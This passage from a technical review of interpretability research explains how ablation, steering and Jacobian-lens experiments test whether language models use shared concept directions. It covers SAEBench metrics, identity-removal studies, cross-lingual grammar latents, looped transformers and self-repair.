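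RAVEL also shows how much a selectivity score depends on the definition of the target. If an edit makes a model treat Paris as a Japanese city, a consistent model should also place it in Asia, but the Iso score counts the change of continent as a failure. RAVEL tests only the listed attributes of the edited entity, so its scores don't reflect damage to other entities or to general ability.

### Scoring probes instead of the model

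Two more tests in SAEBench measure whether a dictionary keeps concepts in separate latents. Both ablate latents and then check the accuracy of linear probes.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example data in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The probe is supposed to detect the profession but also relies on gender. The researchers ablate the latents most associated with gender and test the same probe on balanced data. The score, whose terms *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines, is

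(accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If the biased probe scores 65 percent, ablation raises its score to 80 percent, and a probe trained directly on profession scores 95 percent, the result is (80 − 65)/(95 − 65) = 15/30, or 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation trains one probe for each class, such as each of several professions. It ablates the latents most relevant to one class, then subtracts the other probes' average drop in accuracy from the drop for that class's probe. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses both tests and adds the reconstruction error back after ablation so that only the chosen latents change.

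Both tests take little compute because they use stored activations and don't run the rest of the model, but this also means they cannot show how the ablation affects the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues add that the same probes select the latents and score the effect, so the result may not show how well the features themselves are isolated.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found more basic problems with both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, and recommends against using either test. When 500 latents were ablated, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. On artificial data with known features, Chanin built an ideal dictionary that contained 4,096 true directions and returned their exact values, but spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. Targeted probe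 perturbation was also very noisy at some settings. For example, with 50 latents ablated, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

SAEBench's version of the RAVEL score was far more repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.001 around a mean of 0.706. But a repeatable score does not necessarily show that a dictionary has found the model's features. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders with some of their weights frozen or held near random starting values scored 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. The score still measures how selective those edits were on RAVEL's prompts, but it gives little reason to believe that the edited latents correspond to units the model uses.

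### Two identities in one conversation

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested selectivity with two concepts present in the same prompt. They wrote conversations in which a user hints at two of three traits (race, gender and age), for example by mentioning Kwanzaa or playground games, and the model then recommends five films. They removed the direction for one identity and checked whether the other still influenced the recommendations.

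For each identity, they averaged the difference between the model's activations on conversations with the hints and on matched neutral ones. They removed the part of this direction that lay along the other identity's direction, scaled the result v to length 1, and applied

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

at a few layers. With α = 1 this is ablation by projection. With α = 5, the activation ends up with a component four times as large as the original and pointing the opposite way.

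GPT-4o labelled each recommended film as associated with a particular identity or as neutral. A human who labelled 90 of the films agreed with it on 93 percent of the race labels, 83 percent of the gender labels and 63 percent of the age labels. The main measure was the share of the five films associated with each identity. These are the clearest cases, each at the strength that reduced the target most:

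| Model | Identities hinted at | Removed | α | Change in target share | Change in other share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | race, gender | gender | 5 | −0.169 | +0.004 |
| Mistral 7B | gender, age | gender | 5 | −0.039 | −0.003 |
| Llama 3 8B | race, gender | race | 2 | −0.030 | +0.002 |
| Qwen3 8B | race, age | race | 4 | −0.130 | −0.104 |
| Qwen3 8B | gender, age | gender | 5 | −0.030 | −0.128 |

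The edit could be confined to its target on Mistral and Llama but not on Qwen. On Mistral (first row), it reduced gender-associated films by about 0.85 per list of five and hardly changed the number of race-associated films. On Qwen (last row), it reduced age-associated films about four times as much as the gender-associated films it was aimed at.

The evidence for selectivity is weaker than "two models of three" suggests. Across all 18 combinations of model, identity pair and target, the target share fell significantly in seven, and the other share stayed unchanged in only three of those. In those three, the target share fell significantly only at strengths above that of exact ablation (α = 1). At α = 5, the edited lists had much less overlap with the originals, 0.39 to 0.59 compared with 0.76 to 0.89 at α = 1. So the share of race-associated films can stay constant while many of the individual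 films change.

Yan and colleagues think the spread on Qwen comes from overlap between the identities' representations. They had already made v perpendicular to the other identity's average direction, so any remaining overlap must lie in parts of the representation that the average misses. Shared use by later layers would also fit the result.

The size of the disturbance matters when choosing a control. The first random control projected out a random direction, which removes very little. A stricter control moved the activation along a random direction by as much as the real edit did. For race on Qwen, exact ablation lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.060, while the stricter control raised it by 0.009. At α = 5, the stricter control also changed what the recommended films were about, so some of the change at high strength comes from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

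MMLU would not have revealed that the edit to Qwen also removed a second identity's influence. On 500 questions, the model's accuracy fell by 0.6 points at α = 1 and 2.8 points at α = 5.

Yan and colleagues also measured the distance between lists of recommended films. They converted each list's plot descriptions into a vector and calculated one minus the cosine similarity between two lists' vectors. One could test selectivity by measuring the edited list's distance from the list the model gives when only race is hinted at, and from the list it gives when only gender is. Selectively removing race should increase the first distance and leave the second unchanged. In practice, both distances grew at every intervention strength. Replacing a film changes the setting, genre and characters in the descriptions as well as any association with race, and these changes move the list away from both references.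 The distance therefore measures how much the recommendations changed, but separating the two identities requires counting the films associated with each.

### Does the model use the concept?

A test can support a modest claim about a feature without supporting a stronger one. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, illustrated here with a feature for "written in French".

| Level | Claim | Example |
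|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activation contains some information about the feature. | A classifier using activations detects French better than one without them. |
| 2. Accessibility | A specified kind of decoder can read the feature accurately. | A linear probe recovers it to within a stated error. |
| 3. Identification | The estimated direction is the one the model uses to represent the feature. | The method recovers the French direction itself, apart from its sign and scale. |
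| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activation. | The model behaves the same when it runs on the reconstruction. |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the proposed route. | Ablating French stops the model writing French by the route the researcher describes. |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions. | It correctly predicts what happens when the researcher edits a different layer. |

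A higher level does not always imply the ones below it. For instance, a researcher may be able to steer a model with a direction that mixes several features without having identified any of them.

Decoding a concept supports only the first two levels, because a probe can use information that the model ignores. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which probes scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about chess. Castling rights are correlated with the move number and the way the game is written down, and even random weights pass that information on. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation are also near this end of the scale, because they measure the effect of ablation on probes and not on the model.

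An edit can change the output as intended without working through the mechanism the model normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample that can be reproduced with just two numbers. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for French text and −1 for other text, but later layers ignore it. The second is normally 0 for all text, but the model would write French if it became 1. A researcher finds the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), takes a non-French activation, (−1, 0), and replaces its component along v with that of a French activation, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1), and the model writes French. The direction separates French from other text through the first number, but the edit changes the output through the second, which is normally inactive.

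The opposite mistake is also possible. A model may use a direction and still behave normally after that direction is ablated, because another pathway carries the same information or later layers compensate for the loss.

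## Do many computations read the same concept direction?

Ablation is a poor test of whether many computations use the same direction, because lower accuracy could also come from overlap with other directions or from general damage. Replacing one concept with another, such as France with China, is more informative. If the model then answers "Beijing" when asked for the capital, "Chinese" for the language and "Asia" for the continent, general damage is a very unlikely explanation.

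### The Jacobian lens

The most direct evidence comes from J-lens vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calculates these directions for the tokens in a model's vocabulary, using a method called the Jacobian lens.

A small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and token position t changes the final-layer activations at that position and at later positions. The effect on the final activation at position t′ is approximately linear, so it can be described by a matrix, the Jacobian ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final activation at position t′ per unit change in the j-th number of h.

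The Jacobian depends on the text. In a question about capitals, strengthening the France direction may mainly raise the score of "Paris", whereas in a travel story it may mainly raise the score of "France" itself. To keep only the effect that many texts have in common, the researchers average over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

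They then multiply J_ℓ by W, the fixed matrix that converts a final activation into a score for every token. Each row of WJ_ℓ is the J-lens vector of one token at layer ℓ. This vector points in the direction where a small change to the layer-ℓ activation raises the token's score fastest, on average.

For example, suppose activations have only two numbers and the row of W for "France" is (2, 1). In one prompt the Jacobian has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), so the score of "France" rises by 2.5 per unit of the first number and by 1 per unit of the second. In another prompt the rows are (1, 1) and (−0.5, 1), so the score rises by 1.5 per unit of the first number and by 3 per unit of the second. The J-lens vector for "France" is the average of (2.5, 1) and (1.5, 3), which is (2, 2).

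An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and uses the rows of W directly, as if every layer represented concepts the way the final layer does. It works well in late layers but less well in earlier ones. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, measured by KL divergence, ablating the J-lens vector for that step changed the output about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens vector.

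Fitting a regression to predict the final activation from h, instead of using the Jacobian, would give less precise directions, as Neel Nanda explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's request. A regression learns whatever tends to follow from an activation, including associated concepts that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing.

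By construction, adding the J-lens vector for "France" makes the model more likely to say "France". This doesn't show whether the model also uses the vector to work out that France's capital is Paris.

### One swap, sixteen questions

To answer this question, the researchers applied the same swap to prompts containing different questions about the same item. They chose four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four items and four questions in each. The questions about France, for example, included its capital, the language most people there speak, and its continent. Replacing each item with each of the other three gives 12 swaps per question, or 192 in total. The researchers made each swap at every token position across a band of middle layers, without adjusting it to the question. They counted a swap as a success if the right answer for the new item became the model's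 most likely output.

The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 percent. At double strength it succeeded in 101, or 53 percent. For France and China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent in turn.

Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present before the swap, as measured by cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector. Swaps were most reliable for countries, which were the most strongly present, and worked poorly for number words, which were the most weakly present.

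The arithmetic of the swap probably explains part of this pattern. Exchanging the amounts of France and China in an activation changes each by the difference between them. That difference is 9 if the activation contains 10 units of France and 1 of China, but only 1 if it contains 2 units of France and 1 of China, which may be too little to affect the answer. The better results at double strength fit this explanation. A swap that fails because the change was too small is weak evidence against the idea that many computations read the same direction.

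Number words may be a real exception. The researchers suggest that the model may compute with small numbers without using the J-lens vectors, or may use directions for them that don't line up with the vectors for the tokens "three" or "seven". In either case, an edit along the J-lens vector for "seven" would miss much of what the model does with the number seven.

The results are good evidence of shared use for countries, but they do not establish it for every concept. Shared use most directly predicts that one swap will change all four answers about the same item, and the totals don't show how often that happened.

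### Could the swap insert the answer directly?

Overlap between concept vectors is a simpler explanation for a successful swap. If the J-lens vector for China overlaps with the one for Beijing, swapping in China also adds some Beijing, and the model may say "Beijing" without looking up China's capital. Nanda describes a version in which a general direction for "Frenchness" contributes to the vectors for both France and Paris. Such a direction could also contribute to the vectors for "French" and "Europe", so overlap could produce correct answers to several questions and be mistaken for shared use of one direction.

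The researchers tested this explanation on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. One question asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answered "8", but when they swapped the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", it answered "6". Across the 50 questions, such swaps made the new answer the most likely output in 70 percent of trials.

Swapping the animals took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model first represents the animal and that later layers use it to find the number of legs. If the spider vector worked only because it contained some of the vector for "8", the two swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

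The researchers report this check only for questions with an intermediate step, so some successes in the sixteen-question test could still involve overlap. But the check shows that these models use J-lens vectors as inputs to further computation at least some of the time.

### How strongly later layers respond

A model's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on a particular set of questions. If many components use J-lens vectors, later layers should respond to them more strongly than to arbitrary directions. The researchers tested this on the feed-forward blocks, also known as MLPs. For a direction v of length 1, they fed v alone into the next layer's MLP and calculated

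gain(v) = length of the MLP's output for v / median length of its output for random directions

A gain of 1 therefore means that the MLP responds to v as it does to a typical random direction. For J-lens vectors, the gain was close to 1 in roughly the first third of the model, rose to about 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the end. By comparison, the gain stayed near 1 throughout for the directions that individual neurons in the preceding MLP write to the residual stream. Among the directions of a sparse autoencoder, those most closely aligned with J-lens vectors had the highest gain, and the less aligned half stayed near 1.

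We should expect some amplification because a J-lens vector is an average gradient, and gradients lean towards directions that later layers are sensitive to. In normal use, an MLP also never receives a single direction on its own, and the researchers call their measure a first approximation. A high gain might come from a few neurons that respond very strongly, rather than from many computations using the same direction, but the broad connections between J-lens vectors and the model's weights, mentioned earlier, are evidence against this.

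MLPs work on one token position at a time, so attention has to carry a concept from the position where it appears to the position where the model uses it. Each of the several heads in an attention block selects earlier positions, multiplies the activations there by its own matrix, and adds the result to the current position. To relay a concept well, a head must write a strong signal and preserve the concept's identity. If the input is the vector for France, the output should resemble that vector more than it resembles the vectors for Spain or Tuesday.

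The researchers scored every head in the middle layers on both criteria and selected the best 1 percent, which they call broadcast heads. As a control, they applied one random rotation to all the J-lens vectors, which changes their directions but keeps the angles between them. They then picked the best heads for the rotated vectors in the same way. The broadcast heads scored clearly higher on both criteria than the best heads for the rotated vectors, and higher than the best heads for the directions that MLP neurons write.

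They also ablated the broadcast heads by setting their outputs to zero at every position. For comparison, they ablated five random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 25 highest-scoring J-lens tokens still in the top 25, in the most affected middle layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions in ordinary text where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |
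| Rate at which the model reported an injected concept (0.54 without ablation) | 0.09 | no lower than without ablation |

For the last measure, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, added a J-lens vector at the user's message, and asked what the model detected. To answer correctly, the model has to carry the concept from the message to its reply. Ablating the broadcast heads nearly eliminated this ability but had little effect on ordinary text. The result shows that a small group of heads relays many different concepts, but not how many components use a concept once it arrives.

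These directions are subject to superposition even when many computations read them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that the brain makes some information widely available through a "global workspace". In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues compare this theory with language models and point out that J-lens vectors share their units with everything else the model represents. Ablating one vector could therefore disrupt both the computations that read it and other concepts that overlap with it.

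### One grammar for many languages

Researchers using other methods and models have also found shared directions. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model represents the plural or the past tense separately in each language. They studied the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which Meta trained mostly on English, and Aya 23, which Cohere built for 23 languages.

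For each combination of language and grammatical concept, the researchers trained a linear probe on activations from a middle layer. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each latent contributed to each probe's output. They kept the 32 most influential latents per probe and compared these sets across languages. For some concepts, the overlap (shared latents divided by all latents in either set) reached 50 percent, which is about 21 shared latents for two sets of 32. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

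Ablating every latent that mattered in at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61 percent, near chance. Ablating only the quarter of these latents that mattered in the most languages reduced it to 64 percent. A small set of widely shared latents therefore accounted for most of the probes' performance.

These ablations show what the probes use, but the model itself might rely on something else. To test its behaviour, the researchers had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one shared latent to an unusually high or low value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, although for some concepts changing a single latent often failed. Probes for the other grammatical concepts rarely classified the translated text differently. The method needed tuning for each concept and language, and extreme values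 sometimes produced nonsense. Some latents with a large effect on the probes seemed to have little effect on what the model wrote.

The amount of sharing may be somewhat overstated. The researchers trained the autoencoders mainly on English text, which put little pressure on the autoencoders to learn latents for grammar specific to Turkish or Hebrew. The researchers did check that the autoencoders could reconstruct activations from other languages.

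If a model uses the same latent for plurals in French and German, ablating it cannot remove plurals from French alone. Different concepts also share latents, though less widely. On average, two grammatical values shared 13.9 percent of their multilingual latents, but masculine and singular shared 40.6 percent. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the larger overlap to words that express both, such as the French pronoun "il". An edit aimed at the masculine could therefore easily affect the singular too.

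### Countries and questions as separate parts

A model could reuse its representation of China by combining it with a separate representation of the question. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such separate representations in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used three tasks: naming the capital, currency and language of ten countries; translating eleven English words into Spanish, French and German; and changing eight verbs in five ways, such as putting them in the past tense.

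For each prompt, they took the five most active latents at each token in every layer. They linked latents in neighbouring layers if their values across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After discarding latents active on more than 1 percent of ordinary tokens, they treated each connected group as a component. The most important component for China was identical whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency. The components for "language" were almost the same for China and Nigeria.

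The researchers then tried to recombine the parts. They asked for China's capital, ablated the China component and strengthened the Nigeria component, and the model answered "Abuja". When they instead replaced "capital" with "language", it answered "Chinese". With both replacements, it answered "English", the official language of Nigeria. These are the average success rates:

| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
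|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results agree with the swaps on Claude, despite different methods and models. They also indicate that a shared representation may be a group of directions instead of a single one. When Deng and colleagues edited only the most influential latent, the success rates for countries fell to 83, 83 and 75 percent. Success rates for verbs were much lower, and components specific to each prompt worked best for them. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle relations such as "antonym" and "past tense".

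A component can serve several questions about one concept, such as China, and still be unimportant for questions about another, such as Nigeria. The unedited model answered every question correctly. After the components for one country and fact were ablated, accuracy stayed at 100 percent on verbs and on country questions that did not overlap with the ablated pair, and fell to 93 percent on translation. Ablating verb components was less selective, reducing accuracy to between 63 and 73 percent on all three tasks.

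These experiments used few examples, and the researchers chose by hand which components stood for which concept. They also replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction during the edits, which could itself cause some damage.

### Attention heads shared between tasks

A model can also reuse a component for different concepts. An early study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, then says Robert gave something away, and the model has to name Matthew as the recipient. In the other, the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one.

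The researchers looked for the heads that mattered by replacing the output of individual heads with their output on a slightly different prompt and measuring the effect on the answer. They traced the effects back from the output through earlier heads. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78 percent) served both tasks. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy one of the available options into the answer.

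The tasks differ in how the model chooses the option. In the name task, three "inhibition" heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, and another head directly lowers its score. In the colour task these four heads contribute little, and the model was right only 49.6 percent of the time. When the researchers forced the four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent with no new mistakes. The copying heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the researchers expected from the name task. The copying heads therefore respond to the inhibition signal whether the options are names or colours.

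Some tasks do not share heads this way. Merullo and colleagues note that the heads GPT-2 Small uses to compare numbers have essentially no overlap with those it uses for the name task.

Ablation has different consequences when computations share a direction than when they share only a head. The same copying heads handle both "Matthew" and "blue", but they could still copy "Matthew" after the direction for blue was removed. Removing the signal that other heads use to control the copying could affect every task that depends on that signal. Ablating a country is therefore likely to leave the heads' other uses intact, while ablating an abstract instruction may affect many tasks.

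### Why a model might settle on one direction

Nanda's argument for shared directions starts from how models recall facts. When a model reads a text that mentions Michael Jordan, it has already looked up several facts about him, such as basketball and Chicago, by the time it has processed the word "Jordan". This happens before the model has the context to determine which facts the text will require. Later layers and later token positions then retrieve the relevant ones.

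The concept "basketball" may be useful for naming Jordan's sport, predicting a mention of a stadium, or continuing a news report. The names of many other athletes should produce the same concept. If every component that produces "basketball" used a different direction, every component that uses the concept would have to recognise all of those directions. With a shared direction, each component has to learn only one. Nanda compares this to the parts of a well-organised program, which communicate through a fixed interface.

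Nanda suggests that training may explain why the common direction is related to the vocabulary. In this account, the components have to share a direction, but it makes little difference which one. Each training text may push them towards a somewhat arbitrary direction. But the model also has to output the word "basketball" in many texts, so the pushes towards that word's direction would add up, while the others would tend to cancel out.

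The argument does not apply to concepts with a narrow use. If only one component produces a signal and only one other component uses it, the two can use a private direction instead of the shared one. A model might therefore represent basketball in the shared direction for most purposes and in another direction for a specialised one. Ablating the shared direction would then have wide effects but leave part of the model's use of the concept intact.

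Nanda also expects J-lens vectors to be imperfect estimates of the shared directions, and thinks the errors matter more for interventions than for observing a model. An inexact ablation leaves part of the concept behind, and a stronger edit to remove the rest also adds more of the error. An off-target effect of editing a J-lens vector may therefore come from this error rather than from many computations sharing the concept.

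### A replication on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the Claude experiments on Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They calculated the Jacobian lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000, which should make little difference because the original study found that 10 prompts work almost as well.

Nanda considers the core claims replicated, though several effects were weaker than on Claude. Swapping the item that the model was about to name had a positive but weak effect. The middle layers formed a recognisable group, but with less clear boundaries. Telling the model to keep a concept in mind while it copied unrelated text was moderately successful at making that concept appear among the J-lens tokens. The team also confirmed that J-lens vectors reveal intermediate concepts in multilingual questions, and that swapping these vectors changes the answer. Its experiments with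 planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic failed, and Nanda says experimental error or a less capable model could be the reason.

The most direct evidence on shared use came from questions with an intermediate step. For the question "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?", one can swap the intermediate, France, for another country, or the answer, Paris, for another capital. On Claude, swapping the intermediate took effect in earlier layers, as one would expect if later layers use the country to find the capital. On Qwen, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer consistently worked better.

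Nanda attributes this to the questions being too easy. The team could only use facts that Qwen could recall, and these included pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be closely related. The model might then combine "Frenchness" with "capital city" without first representing France. If so, part of the effect of swapping France came from its overlap with Paris, and the Qwen result is not good evidence that later layers use the France vector as an input. Ablating France could also weaken "Paris" directly, and a researcher who saw only the wrong answers might mistake this overlap for several computations reading the France vector.

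The review reports no attempt to repeat on Qwen either the sixteen-question test or the measurements of MLP gain and broadcast heads. So the evidence that a model uses one vector to answer many different questions, and that the weights favour such vectors, still comes from the Claude models.

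## What breaks when a shared direction is removed, and what survives?

Removing a direction breaks an ability only if the ability depends on that direction and the model can't get the same information elsewhere. For instance, a model might continue a Spanish text by using the Spanish words and grammar already in it, without using its vector for the word "Spanish". So removing the direction for France might not damage many abilities, even if many components read it.

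### Naming a language and writing in it

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this with eight short passages whose language is obvious but never stated. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. They swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the one for another language at every token of the question.

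When researchers swapped the Spanish direction for the French one, the model identified the language of a Spanish passage as French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Across the eight passages, the model's answers when naming the language or recalling facts related to it followed the swap almost every time, while its ability to continue the passage and detect the inserted sentence was largely unaffected.

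The language's name appeared among the top J-lens tokens about equally often in all four tasks. The vector was therefore present while the model continued the passage, but the continuation did not depend on it.

The swap changed the activations on the question but not those on the passage, so attention could still bring in information about Spanish from the passage. This may be why the model kept writing Spanish. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether it would still do so if the vector were missing from every position.

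### Counting characters

A second experiment used eleven passages with line breaks at a regular width. To continue such a passage, a model has to keep track of the line length. The researchers asked the model to continue the passage, report the number of characters in a line, or give only the first letter of that number. They then swapped the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, at every position.

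For one passage, the reported count changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter changed from F to S, but the line breaks stayed where they were. No number tokens appeared in the J-lens readout while the model continued this passage. They appeared at 20 positions when it had to report the count, and at even more when it had to give the first letter, although it never output a number in that case.

The number vectors were almost absent, so the swap exchanged little, and the unchanged line breaks are weak evidence about how well the model withstands an edit. The unchanged line breaks and the missing number tokens together suggest that the model tracks line length in some other form. The language experiment is the stronger test of what survives an edit because the vector was present and the swap changed it.

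Another experiment in the same study separated two forms of the same information. The researchers built difference-in-means directions for properties such as "written in Python" and "past tense", then removed the part of each that a few J-lens vectors could express. When they told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, the J-lens reading for "python" rose by several standard deviations, but the reading along the remaining direction hardly changed. Text that had the property shifted that reading by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly shifted the reading along the tense direction while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Editing the J-lens vector for "past" could therefore leave most of the model's representation of tense in place.

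### Removing the ten most active directions

The swaps changed one concept at a time. To find out what depends on J-lens vectors in general, the researchers removed the ten most active ones at every token position, across a band of layers. They spared the vectors for the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens. Otherwise, the ablation might stop the model from saying "Paris" just by suppressing the word, even if the reasoning that led to it was intact. They tested light, medium and heavy ablations, which covered different ranges of layers. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium range.

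Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally gave correct answers to nearly all the questions with an unspoken intermediate step, but heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to almost zero. At most positions in ordinary text, the ablation changed the model's predictions much less. The predictions that did change tended to depend on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model still wrote fluently, but its predictions were more generic.

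The researchers also tested the ablation on fourteen tasks:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Close to the unablated score, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a given text, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Well below the score of the smaller, unablated Claude Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia, questions with an intermediate step, translation, writing sonnets |
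| More robust when the model wrote out its steps | School maths problems, with and without written steps |

General damage can't explain this pattern, because the same heavy ablation left five tasks almost untouched. But part of the contrast may come from the scoring, since a disturbance shows up more easily in some tasks' scores than in others. In most of the tasks that survived, the model chooses between a few options or copies from a text, whereas in the tasks whose scores fell, it must produce the answer itself. For example, MMLU and trivia both require the model to recall facts, but only MMLU lists the possible answers.

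The maths results fit the idea of alternative routes. A model that has written "so she has 12 apples left" can read the 12 from the text at the next step. Without written steps, it has to hold the number in its activations, where the ablation can remove it.

The researchers also tested a narrower ablation, confined to the first third of the layers where J-lens vectors are informative. They asked the model to narrate its stream of consciousness and had another model judge whether the replies used the language of experience. The ablation greatly reduced such language, while control disturbances of the same size left it near its normal level. With the ablation, descriptions of a person opening a long-awaited letter stayed detailed and coherent but read something like a log of events. In stories, the ablation reduced the language of experience but lowered quality only slightly. Claude Haiku 4.5,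 however, lost coherence before its style changed.

### One direction or ten

Researchers can learn little about the effect of removing one vector by removing ten at once. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared the two interventions in three open models. Qwen 3.6 27B is an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. The other two, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125, are looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing an output. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn runs a block of four layers 16 times. In a looped model, a researcher can edit one pass and see whether the next pass undoes the edit.

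Wang and Reid also repeated the sixteen-question swap test from the previous section. The swap succeeded in 42 percent of 192 trials on Qwen, compared with 40 percent on Claude. The evidence that one vector serves many questions therefore extends beyond the Claude models.

The ablation tests used questions that each model normally answered correctly, and removed the J-lens vector for the concept the question was about. Qwen kept 72 percent of its correct answers, Ouro 71 percent and Huginn 61 percent. Removing the vector for an unrelated word left every answer intact. The choice of vector therefore matters, although this control was not matched for size.

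Most answers thus stayed correct without the vector for the concept they were about. When the researchers removed that vector only during Ouro's second loop, all 42 correct answers stayed correct. At each position and layer, they then projected out the ten J-lens vectors that together best reconstructed the activation.

| Where the edit applied | Answers kept, one direction removed | Answers kept, ten directions removed |
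|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers | 72% | 64% |
| Ouro, second loop only | 100% (42 of 42) | 14% (6 of 42) |
| Huginn, all edited stretches | 61% (17 of 28) | 4% (1 of 28) |
| Huginn, last stretch only | 61% (17 of 28) | 0% (0 of 28) |

Removing ten directions that belonged to random words left 87 to 97 percent of answers intact, so removing ten arbitrary dimensions did little harm.

Wang and Reid conclude that Ouro's later loops can restore a single missing direction but not the wider set. If only the France vector is missing, for example, a later loop might rebuild it from the remaining information about Paris, French and Europe. However, the ten-direction edit is a less specific test of the concept's role, because the ten vectors may include the answer's own. Removing only the answer's vector left Qwen with 53 percent of its correct answers, Ouro with 19 percent and Huginn with none.

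The swaps on Ouro show the rebuilding more directly. When a swap in the second loop alone failed, the new answer typically ranked 7th among all tokens at the end of that loop. By the end of the fourth loop, it had fallen to 44th and the original answer was back in first place. Swaps in the fourth loop alone, which no later loop could undo, often failed too, because the original answer was already in first place and the swap was too weak to displace it. Swaps succeeded 21 percent of the time in the second loop alone, 25 percent in the fourth alone, and 38 percent when the researchers applied them in all of loops two to four.

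Huginn rebuilds its contents from the input, which it receives again at every pass. When the researchers cut off this input halfway through, the answer's median rank fell from 11th to 2,749th within one pass. A concept that stays readable throughout the run may therefore look stored when the model is recomputing it.

An ordinary transformer has no loops, but its later layers can also write a concept back. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimated directions for unspoken intermediate steps without using the J-lens, then split each direction into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28 percent. When the researchers held the amounts of the relevant J-lens vectors at their original values in every layer, swapping the remainder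 changed the answer in only 6 percent, so the remainder had mostly worked by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-lens vectors.

### Counterweights

Ablation can also seem weak because other components compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In the name task, where a model must identify who received something, GPT-2 Small normally relies on a few attention heads to copy the right name. When researchers ablated those heads, a backup head became active, and heads that normally make the right name less likely did so less strongly.

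Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. Some components already counteract the ablated component during normal use, and they do so less when its signal disappears. Suppose one component adds 4 points to the score of the right answer, and a second responds to the first by subtracting 1, for a total of 3. When the first is removed, the second subtracts nothing, and the total is 0. Ablation therefore lowers the score by 3 points, although the first component was contributing 4.

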